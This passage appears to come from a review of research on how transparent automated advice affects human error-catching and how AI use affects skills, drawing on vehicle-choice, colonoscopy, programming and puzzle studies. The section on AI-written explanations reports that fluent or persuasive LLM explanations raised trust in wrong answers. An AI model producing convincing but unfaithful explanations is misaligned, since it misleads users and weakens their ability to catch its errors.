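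Even a clear average gain would not show that people catch more errors. The meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues also found that people depended more on transparent automation, and depending on a system that is usually right raises their scores. Researchers have to count responses to right and wrong advice separately, as in Liu's stress test.

### Choosing a vehicle

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect it. The importance of these factors varied between missions, and hazards such as thunderstorms could change their values. A program recommended one vehicle as Plan A and offered the other as Plan B. People had a minute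 to choose a plan and say whether the program's information was accurate.

Everyone saw the program's final scores for both vehicles. Half also saw which hazards it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. Suppose a storm delayed a vehicle by 14 minutes but the program added only 10. People with the fuller display saw the 10 beside the storm symbol and could compare it with the 14 on the map. The others saw only a total that was four minutes too low, and had to redo the calculation to find the mistake.

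The fuller display helped people use good advice. When the plan was right, they both accepted it and judged the information correctly 94 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for people with the simpler display. Their correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds instead of 18, and they reported a lower workload. Because they had to judge the information as well as choose the plan, the improvement probably wasn't only due to a greater willingness to agree.

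But the fuller display did not help people reject bad advice. Among the half of participants whose program was reliable on 90 percent of missions, people rejected 65 percent of its wrong plans with the fuller display and 67 percent with the simpler one. They accepted about a third of the wrong plans even though the evidence against those plans was on the screen.

For the other participants, the program was right on only 65 percent of missions, and those with the fuller display rejected 76 percent of its wrong plans. People may therefore have checked less carefully when the program was usually right. These rates are imprecise because people using the more reliable program saw at most 12 wrong plans each. Gegoff and colleagues could not tell whether people had ignored the extra information or looked at it without understanding it.

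Tatasciore and colleagues found a similar pattern among 131 students using a program that was right 75 percent of the time. In the group that saw no information about the program's confidence, the fuller display raised acceptance of right plans from 85 to 91 percent, while rejection of wrong plans barely changed, from 72 to 73 percent. Given the program's accuracy, the overall share of correct decisions would have risen from about 82 percent to 86 or 87 percent. The same group had chosen the right vehicle 84 percent of the time in practice missions without the program. The program may therefore have helped them only slightly, and only when it was transparent, although 20 practice missions give only a rough estimate of how well they could do alone.

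The benefit does not always appear. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two later experiments on the same task in which the fuller display made decisions faster but no more accurate. When people could choose their display, they opened the fuller one on 41 percent of missions, and having the choice did not improve their accuracy either. The team still found that transparency improved accuracy when it pooled its results on this task.

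### Confidence figures and advance instructions

A system could also direct people's attention by showing when it is unsure. Tatasciore and colleagues showed about half of their students a label for each recommendation, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The labels matched the program's accuracy, which was 90 percent for "highly confident" recommendations and 60 percent for "somewhat confident" ones.

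The students used the labels but did no better overall. When the program was highly confident rather than somewhat confident, they accepted more of its right plans (91 percent instead of 87) but rejected fewer of its wrong ones (64 percent instead of 74). The labels changed how readily the students agreed with the program but did not make them better at telling right plans from wrong ones.

Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from confidence figures. In their simulation, 56 students steered a ship to avoid collisions, using advice from a program, and half of them saw the program's confidence figures. The figures did not measurably change how often students followed the advice or how safely they steered. This may have been partly because the figures varied so little. The program was right 59 percent of the time on the hardest problems and always right on the easiest, but its stated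 confidence ranged only from 65 to 80 percent.

Better figures would not help with an error that the system cannot detect, such as the ward software's invented blood results.

Explaining the program's rules beforehand seemed more useful. Ships should normally turn right to pass behind another ship, but the program sometimes recommended turning left. In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that the program took the normal rule into account. The students followed 61 percent of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48 percent in an earlier experiment without this explanation. They also followed fewer of its wrong recommendations, 68 percent compared with 85 percent.

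A designer would want this pattern, but the researchers had changed the program as well as the instructions, and they compared two separate experiments instead of assigning students at random. Each student also saw only four wrong recommendations. The result is a reason to test advance instruction properly, especially since people could remember a general rule about how a system works when the system goes down.

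### Explanations written by AI

A language model's fluent explanation of its answer may make people more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 students puzzles where they had to find the pattern that completed a grid. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, either text or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after they saw the answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, did not rise after they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

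The researchers then gave 100 other students ten hard puzzles each. Twenty worked alone, and the rest had help from an AI that answered six of the ten correctly. Students who read a language model's explanations corrected its errors in 13 of 80 cases (16.2 percent), while students who saw the AI's probability for every possible answer did so in 30 of 80 (37.5 percent). The difference across the four aided groups narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .055). The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI models, so the two groups did not necessarily see the same errors.

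The low figure may also reflect how hard the puzzles were. Some students may have doubted the AI's answer despite its explanation but failed to find the right one. Students without AI solved only 24.6 percent of the puzzles. The probabilities may have helped partly by suggesting a second choice, which a student could pick without understanding the puzzle.

Explanations worked much better on questions from a law school admission test, which require reasoning about written arguments. Another 80 students answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right about six of them. The table shows the results in percent.

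| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

Students who read the AI's explanations did better than the AI alone, which scored 60 percent. They used good advice more and also caught more errors, while the vehicle displays did not achieve both. They still failed to correct more than half of the errors. Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should match support to the task, and suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems, where a reader can compare each step with the question. But the AI model and the quality of its explanations also differed between the two tasks, so the experiments cannot show which difference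 mattered.

Other research suggests that an explanation helps people catch errors when its flaws are visible. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users trusted answers less when they found the explanation unhelpful, and most of those answers were wrong. The more an explanation convinced them, the worse they were at detecting wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not clearly improve average accuracy. Training a model to write more convincing explanations could therefore make its errors harder to find.

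### Following an explanation and reconstructing it

Lin and colleagues argue that reading a rationale is different from being able to regenerate it. The programmer who looks after refunds might read that her code waits for the bank's confirmation so that it never pays twice, and agree. If a confirmation then gets lost, she has to work out what the code will do in a case the explanation did not mention. She could follow the explanation just by seeing that each step was reasonable, but now she has to know which steps matter and what would happen if one of them changed.

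Users may not realise what they can't do without the system's explanation. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, cites research that found only a weak correlation between people's confidence that they had understood technical material and their measured understanding. Asking users whether an explanation was clear is therefore a poor test of what they could do without it.

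The same paper separates bounded checks, which can take less work than producing the answer, from unbounded ones, which require something close to full competence. Substituting a number back into an equation is a bounded check, while judging an unfamiliar proof is usually unbounded. Transparency can make some checks bounded. For example, anyone who can compare 10 with 14 can find the error on the fuller vehicle display, even if they could not choose a vehicle unaided. An explanation can therefore help people verify an answer without enabling them to reconstruct the reasoning.

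Lin and colleagues' distinction also leaves open the possibility that people learn from explanations. Students learn from textbooks and worked examples, and someone who reads a good reason for every recommendation might gradually learn to make the decisions alone. To test this, researchers have to remove the system and measure how well people decide without it.

### After the aid is removed

Patton and colleagues did so in a simulation of ships at sea. On each trial, six other ships moved around the participant's ship, and one was hostile, either hunting the participant's ship or shadowing it by copying its movements. Participants moved their own ship, watched how the others responded, and then had to identify the hostile ship and its behaviour. The 126 participants in the analysis did this eight times unaided, 16 times with an automated aid and twice more without it.

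The aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile. Half of the participants also saw a reason, such as how many of the last 15 moves the ship had spent shadowing theirs. With the aid, participants were right about 75 percent of the time, roughly 25 percentage points better than before, but the aid itself was right 87 percent of the time. Showing reasons did not significantly change accuracy while the aid was present, or how often people followed the aid when it was wrong. People seemed to read the reasons, since they paused longer when the first one appeared.

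After the aid was removed, people who had seen its reasons were right 50 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the others. This difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .11), but two trials per person are too few to show whether seeing the reasons helped. The results are compatible with no benefit and with a large benefit of around 20 percentage points, so they neither support transparency as a way to preserve ability nor rule it out.

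Overall, people did worse after using the aid than before. Patton and colleagues had thought the aid might free people to learn how hostile ships behave. They suggest that keeping track of all the ships left people too little mental capacity to do so. Participants knew the aid would disappear for the last two trials, so surprise probably does not explain the decline. But no group worked the whole session without the aid, so it is hard to separate the effect of using it from other changes over that time.

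A stronger experiment would include such a group, give everyone more trials at the end and, like the extended chess test, change the problems to see whether people can apply what they remember. How people read the explanations could also matter. Users might learn more from designs that make them reason first than from explanations that come with the answer.

### Where explanations could help in a failure

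On the ward, transparency would help most with the silent error. If a note beside bed 14 said that the laboratory had sent no results, the nurse could telephone the laboratory, even if she could not calculate the patient's risk herself. Ideally, the note would appear only when results were missing. The people who accepted a third of the wrong vehicle plans did so with the evidence on every screen, and if the ward system always showed its evidence, the nurse would have forty patients' evidence to read every hour.

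If the whole screen went blank, she would lose the explanations along with the ranking. She would have only what she had learned from them and whatever the hospital had saved. A printout from an hour earlier with each patient's main warning signs would help her start a new ranking, whereas a printout of the ranking alone would soon be out of date and would not show her what to look for.

When a system's accuracy declines gradually, each explanation might be correct and still not reveal the problem. After the transplant unit opens, the software could correctly show which signs it used for every new patient, but those signs might no longer predict who will become ill. To detect the decline, the hospital would have to compare months of predictions with the patients' outcomes.

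An explanation also takes time to read, and it has to identify the cause, which the messages on Flight 447 did not. When people have only seconds to act, one clear message about the fault would probably be more useful than a full account of the system's reasoning.

The family of the man in bed 14 can wait longer for an answer, but a fluent account written afterwards could mislead them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, the explanations that users rated most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer were generated independently of that process. The hospital would do better to keep the data and the ranking from that night, which would show that the software had received no blood test results.

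## Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Two clinical studies measured how well doctors detected growths in the bowel without AI after they had worked with it. The first, in Poland, found a clear drop, and the second, in Norway, found no significant change. Many of these doctors had practised the skill for years, unlike the students in most of the laboratory experiments.

### The examination and the software

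In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while watching the video for polyps (growths on the bowel wall). Some polyps are adenomas, which the doctor removes because they can develop into cancer, typically over five to ten years.

Detection software analyses the colonoscopy video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides whether it is one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to miss a polyp. The polyp may never come into view, or it may appear on the screen but the doctor doesn't recognise it. The boxes can help only with the second.

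The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Guidelines recommend at least 25 percent. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each extra percentage point is associated with a 3 percent lower risk of bowel cancer after the examination. The measure is crude, because a doctor who finds one adenoma and misses three others scores the same as one who finds all four.

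The software usually raises this rate. Zhang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients in which the rate rose by about a fifth, mainly because doctors found more very small growths. However, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancer or deaths.

### Four Polish centres

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI detection software as part of a trial that switched it on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations on the days without AI with those from the three months before the software arrived. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

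The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent) before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 examinations without AI (22.4 percent) afterwards. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95 percent interval 0.53 to 0.89).

If the association with later cancer also held for falling detection rates, a six-point drop would mean roughly a fifth more cancers after colonoscopy. This is probably an overestimate. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), so the doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths.

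Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit, because doctors working without AI may have performed worse than usual after using it on other days. A later American study avoided this problem by comparing whole facilities. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that the detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at 42 veterans' facilities that received the software and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at 97 that did not. The benefit therefore can't come entirely from a decline among doctors in the comparison group.

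### Other explanations for the drop

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from the effects of other changes at about the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without AI.

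Venet Osmani, a researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. But their total workload may have grown much less than these figures indicate, because the study counted only diagnostic examinations and screening examinations had stopped.

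A change in the patients is harder to rule out. The second group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but its patients were also slightly younger. The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was at least 60, but they did not know why 37 percent of the patients needed the examination. People from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 examinations. This is also below the original 28.4 percent, although the difference was not statistically significant. If the software had raised an unchanged rate by its usual fifth, the result would have been about 34 percent. Whatever lowered detection therefore probably affected the days with AI too. Detection would have fallen on both kinds of days if patients had fewer adenomas or if doctors had stopped searching as hard.

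A few doctors also strongly influenced the result. Detection fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, so the women account for roughly two-thirds of the overall drop. With so few doctors, this is weak evidence that men and women differ, but it is a good reason to doubt that 19 other doctors would show the same average decline.

Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Osmani doubted that people with so much experience could lose it in three months and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The doctors had also kept practising, with 795 unaided examinations in the first period and 648 in the second.

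Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support, and another in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI. Both results suggest a change in how doctors search rather than a loss of ability.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the software to spot polyps may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. The Polish study did not measure either of these or record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so it cannot show whether this happened.

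van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off, much like the drills that Lin and colleagues propose. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI in almost half of their examinations. If the software caused their decline, routine work without it did not prevent that. Practice might need to include feedback on missed polyps, which doctors rarely get in ordinary work. Replying to the letters, three of the study's authors said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

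### Thirteen Norwegian doctors

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Six of the doctors were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and the other seven had performed between 100 and 1,000. Together they carried out 5,013 examinations. Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study.

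The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The odds ratios in the table compare the last phase with the first.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

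The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had the software. The experienced doctors did not, so they may have paid it little attention. Neither group's final detection rate differed significantly from its initial one.

The inexperienced doctors' odds ratio of 1.03 indicates almost no change, although their group's detection rate makes it look as though they kept more than half of their improvement. The two figures differ because different doctors performed most of the examinations in the last phase. Three with fairly low detection rates performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations, while some with higher rates performed more than 100. If every doctor had kept the same rate as before AI, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8 percent.

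### What the Norwegian intervals leave open

The study found no significant change in detection rates, but it cannot rule out a loss of about five percentage points in either group, or a moderate gain. For the experienced group, the interval for the odds ratio extends down to 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23.1 percent. For the inexperienced group, the lower limit of 0.79 would mean a fall from 31.9 to about 27.0 percent. The upper limits would mean rises to about 30.7 percent for the experienced group and 38.6 percent for the inexperienced group.

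Two features of the study could have hidden a loss among the inexperienced doctors. First, their patients in the last phase were older than those in the first (median age 61 versus 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make polyps more likely. The odds ratios in the table account for which doctor performed each examination but not for these differences. Second, the doctors were still gaining experience. On average, 17 months separated their examinations in the first and last phases, and they might have improved more over that time if they had never used AI. No group worked without AI throughout for comparison.

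### How far the two studies disagree

The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside both Norwegian intervals, but the studies' intervals overlap. A fall from about 28 to 25 percent among experienced doctors would be compatible with both studies. A rough calculation from the intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference between the Polish result and that of the experienced Norwegian doctors, so even this difference could be due to chance.

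There are also good reasons why the results might differ:

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Finding counted | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| AI during the final unaided examinations | Still in use on other days | Removed |
| AI-assisted examinations per doctor in the analysis | About 39 | About 134 |
| Unaided examinations compared | 1,443 | 3,274 |

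The first difference could matter a great deal because the software helps most with tiny polyps. Doctors who rely on it might get worse mainly at finding those, and the Norwegian measure would miss that decline. The measure also depends on doctors' own estimates of a polyp's size, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas.

Pedersen and colleagues emphasise the second difference, suggesting that unaided performance may suffer while doctors use AI on other days and recover once AI is removed. This would fit a change in habits better than a lost skill, but neither study followed the same doctors through both situations. The amount of exposure does not simply explain the results, because the Norwegian doctors had used AI in more of the counted examinations. But if those with experience mostly ignored the AI, they had little reason to change how they searched.

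The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital whose software fails overnight, because the hospital's doctors will have been using AI the day before. The Norwegian study is more informative about what happens once they have worked without it for some time.

### Japan, and doctors who trained with AI

In Japan, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who continued to use AI for much longer. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, they analysed 4,712 examinations over three years at a centre that had the software in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25 percent maintained higher rates in the rooms without AI, and the others showed no significant change. This suggests that continued use does not inevitably cause a decline, but three more years of experience could have concealed some harm.

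Henry and East (2026) raised a different concern about the same data in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. Doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without the software and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. Henry and East suggested that the boxes might distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across, so unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely explanation. This seems right, since growths of that size are hard to overlook, but the dispute shows why a higher detection rate does not always mean a better examination.

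Doctors who learn colonoscopy with AI might never develop the skill to do it unaided in the first place. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three doctors who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5 percent and the other group in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained doctors also appeared to spend about a minute longer on inspection, possibly because they had learned from frequent alerts to look closely. But trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 percent in earlier research cited in the study, so a five-point difference between two groups of three could easily be due to differences between the individual doctors.

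Concern about deskilling is widespread in medicine. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Evidence that this happens is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning and classed the evidence for skill loss as a "signal", meaning it comes from a single study or from designs that leave other explanations open.

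A better experiment would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test them all without it on similar patients. The American study had suitable groups but did not measure how well doctors detected lesions without AI after they had used it. Its organisers have since decided to buy the software for every veterans' facility, which will make it harder to find a comparison group there that has not used it.

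### Seeing a polyp and understanding a failure

Deskilling matters for Lin and colleagues' threshold only when supervision requires the lost skill, and supervising colonoscopy software partly does. If the software draws a box around a harmless fold, the doctor can look at the fold and dismiss it. But if the software misses a polyp, nothing on the screen prompts a check, so the doctor has to spot the polyp unaided. Detection rates are therefore relevant to verification capacity.

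They do not measure whether a doctor could work out why the software failed. Suppose an update makes it miss flat growths. One doctor might find every flat growth without noticing that the software keeps missing them. A colleague who finds fewer might realise that the growths the software missed were all flat, warn the department and call back patients whose examinations need repeating.

Researchers could test this with recorded examinations in which the software has one consistent fault. They would ask doctors what kind of growth it misses, which patients are at risk and when they would stop using it. They would then use a second set of recordings, without the software's boxes, to measure how well the same doctors detect polyps on their own.

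## Programmers and puzzle solvers without their AI assistant

Most of the colonoscopy doctors could find polyps before they began using the software, so they had a skill to lose. Someone who uses AI for a task they have never learned has no earlier understanding to regain if the AI fails, and must learn the task for the first time.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, uses *K*₀ and *K*₁ for what a person can do without AI at the start and end of a period. If *K*₁ is lower than *K*₀, the person has lost ability. If *K*₁ is not lower than *K*₀ but is lower than it would have been had the person not used AI during the period, some ability never formed. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title to describe people who never become good at something.

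An employee's scores can rise even when the second problem is present, so an employer has to compare them with the scores of people who worked without AI. Experienced employees can have the problem too. Fan points out that a professional programmer is a beginner again when faced with an unfamiliar code library.

### Learning a new code library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial at Anthropic with 52 programmers who used the language Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. Twenty-six of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant, a chat window running GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The other 26 had only web search and the instructions.

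Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to fetch records and handle missing ones. Then they took a 14-question quiz without AI. They knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers had asked them to work as fast as they could.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average out of 27, or about 15 percent of the available points. Shen and Tamkin give 17 percent, and Anthropic's summary of the trial gives averages of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the other group. The gap is large, at 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance, but everyone in it completed both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

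The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors, and narrowest on questions about reading code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some of those errors could teach people about Trio. One warning, for example, appears when a programmer starts an operation without telling the program to wait for it, and fixing it requires understanding how Trio schedules operations. Running into more of these errors could plausibly explain the gap, but the researchers had not planned to compare types of question and did not control how many errors people met.

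The quiz measured what people knew a few minutes after the tasks, not how long the AI users would have needed to learn Trio once they had to. The other group reached its score after about 25 minutes of work, so an AI user could probably have caught up in an afternoon. That delay is a small problem when there is one library and time to learn it, but a bigger one when a program stops working and depends on twenty libraries that nobody on the team has learned.

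### Different ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
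| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The differences are large, but people chose how to use the assistant, and the groups are tiny. People who already understand this kind of programming may find it easier to ask good questions about concepts. Anthropic's summary makes no causal claim about these patterns. The seven people who asked only about concepts also scored about as well as the average person without AI, so the table is little evidence that careful use beats having no assistant.

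People who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than people who pasted it but scored no better, which suggests that retyping is not an easy remedy.

AI does not always reduce learning. Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people studied with or without access to an assistant. Those with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, and kept most of that advantage a week later. People again chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations gained most, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains once it was gone.

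### Finding errors in code they had just made

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested understanding of particular programs rather than knowledge of a library, using something close to the bug-injection test that Lin and colleagues recommend. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of code by hand, produced another with an AI chat assistant, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three pieces and asked the participants, who had not known this was coming, to find the errors without AI.

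| Code | Errors found | Time spent looking | Found by remembering the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 59.3% |
| Produced with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 34.3% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | – |

People understood the AI-assisted code less well than code they had written by hand, but much better than a stranger's. After adjusting for experience and other differences, Oertel and colleagues estimated that people needed about 22 percent less time per error in the code they had written by hand than in the AI-assisted code (*p* = 0.043).

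People saved much more time by using AI than they later lost looking for errors. Producing the code took an average of 14 and a half minutes with AI and almost 25 minutes without it, a saving of ten minutes, while looking for errors took an extra 30 seconds. But they missed one error in five in the AI's code, compared with about one in nine in their own, and a missed error could easily take up more than ten minutes.

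Each program was a single function, and people checked it soon after producing it. Memory would help less after six months, though that is also true of handwritten code. Some participants expected the gap to be wider for larger programs. One participant who had barely checked the AI's code said, "That's a problem for my future self."

People did not always notice the difference. Before they looked for errors, 18 of 33 rated their understanding of the handwritten and AI-assisted code the same. All of them later agreed that they generally understand generated code less well.

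### Logic puzzles with help at a price

People who ask for help differ in other ways from people who don't, so it is hard to learn the effect of asking by comparing them. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) addressed this by randomly varying the price of help. Each puzzle had six objects to put in order and five clues that together allowed only one correct order. The 124 people in the analysis solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, then under one of three conditions for 20 minutes, and then alone again.

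In two of the conditions, people could press a button for "AI help", which revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. They earned a point for each puzzle they solved and lost points for each request, 0.1 in one condition and 0.18 in the other. The help was simulated and always correct, so the experiment tests the effect of easy help, not the effect of an AI's explanations or mistakes.

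| | No help | Expensive help | Cheap help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42 | 39 | 43 |
| Average number of requests | – | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Improvement from first to last phase, in correct objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the last phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

The bottom row shows the clearest result of the random assignment. People who had been offered cheap help later took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than people who were never offered any (*p* = 0.01), and were about as accurate. The differences in requests and in overall improvement point the same way, but the evidence is weak because each passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided *p* < 0.10). Expensive help did not slow people down, so having a help button was not enough to cause the delay.

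All three groups improved. In Fan's notation, *K*₁ was higher than *K*₀ on average even with cheap help, so the experiment gives some evidence that people missed some learning, but none that they lost ability they already had.

Other results depend on who chose to ask for help. Of the 82 people who could get help, 49 used it at least once. In the last phase, those 49 placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for everyone else. People who found the puzzles difficult had more reason to ask, though, and might have been slower anyway.

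Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, even after allowing for initial ability. The number of requests did not predict improvement. This suggests that trying first matters more than avoiding help, but people chose how long to try, so the finding doesn't establish cause. An experiment could test this by making some people wait before they can ask.

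### Why scores with help were misleading

Wu and colleagues also used each person's performance in the middle phase, when some had help, to predict their final performance. People who had used help finished 0.22 correct objects per minute below the prediction, and the others finished 0.15 above it. These differences are a single result, because the researchers fitted one line to everybody and its errors have to cancel out. Among people with the same score in the middle phase, those who had used help went on to produce about 0.37 fewer correct objects per minute.

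For example, suppose one player works out all six positions in two minutes, while another works out four in the same time and buys the other two. Both have placed six objects, but only the first has shown that she can do so alone. When the button disappears, the second player has two more positions to work out.

This would happen even if the help had not harmed anyone's learning, so the overprediction is poor evidence that help makes people worse. But it is a good reason not to judge a person's unaided ability from assisted work. An employer who sees two programmers deliver equally good features with AI cannot tell which of them could repair one without it.

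### Eight years of competitive programming

These experiments lasted about an hour or two, but people build skill over years. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of the website Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Programmers use the site to practise on problems and compete for a chess-like rating. Yao argues that AI can replace practice by solving the problem for the learner, or support it by providing hints and checks while the learner still does the work.

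Codeforces does not record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practised. Someone who submits an AI's finished solutions should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Yao combined these three signs into one score.

Among users who did not appear in the records of two elite contests that ban AI, those with a score one standard deviation higher gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, against an average gain of 300. Among users who did appear in the records, there was no clear relationship. At the finals of one of these contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, people who had started competing after AI coding tools arrived had slightly better results if they had shifted more towards AI-style practice. A typical difference in that shift corresponded to about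 0.12 more problems solved by the person's team, compared with an average of 4.8 (*p* = 0.055).

Yao proposes that the contests' qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, keep out people who let it replace their practice, so those who get through have mostly used it to support their practice. This would account for all three results, but the evidence for it is thin. The apparent signs of AI use may have another cause, since people who began competing shortly before the tools existed practised in much the same way at the same stage of their careers. The rating result also depends on which users stayed active. People could use AI in Codeforces contests, so the ratings are an imperfect measure of what they can do alone.

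A randomised experiment that Yao describes also found mixed effects. Patent lawyers worked with AI for three months and then did a task without it. The senior lawyers did better than a comparison group. The junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did well and more did badly. AI may have helped some of them learn, while for others it did the work they would have learned from.

### Unwilling to work without AI

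People can depend on a tool even when they are still able to work without it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this kind of dependence when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. It paid them to work on their own open-source projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for.

In the second round, which began in August 2025, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those METR surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

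One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. This participant could presumably still program without AI. The developers in METR's study had a median of ten years' experience, and nothing in the report shows that they had become worse at programming. They may have thought it a waste of time to work without AI when they could work faster with it.

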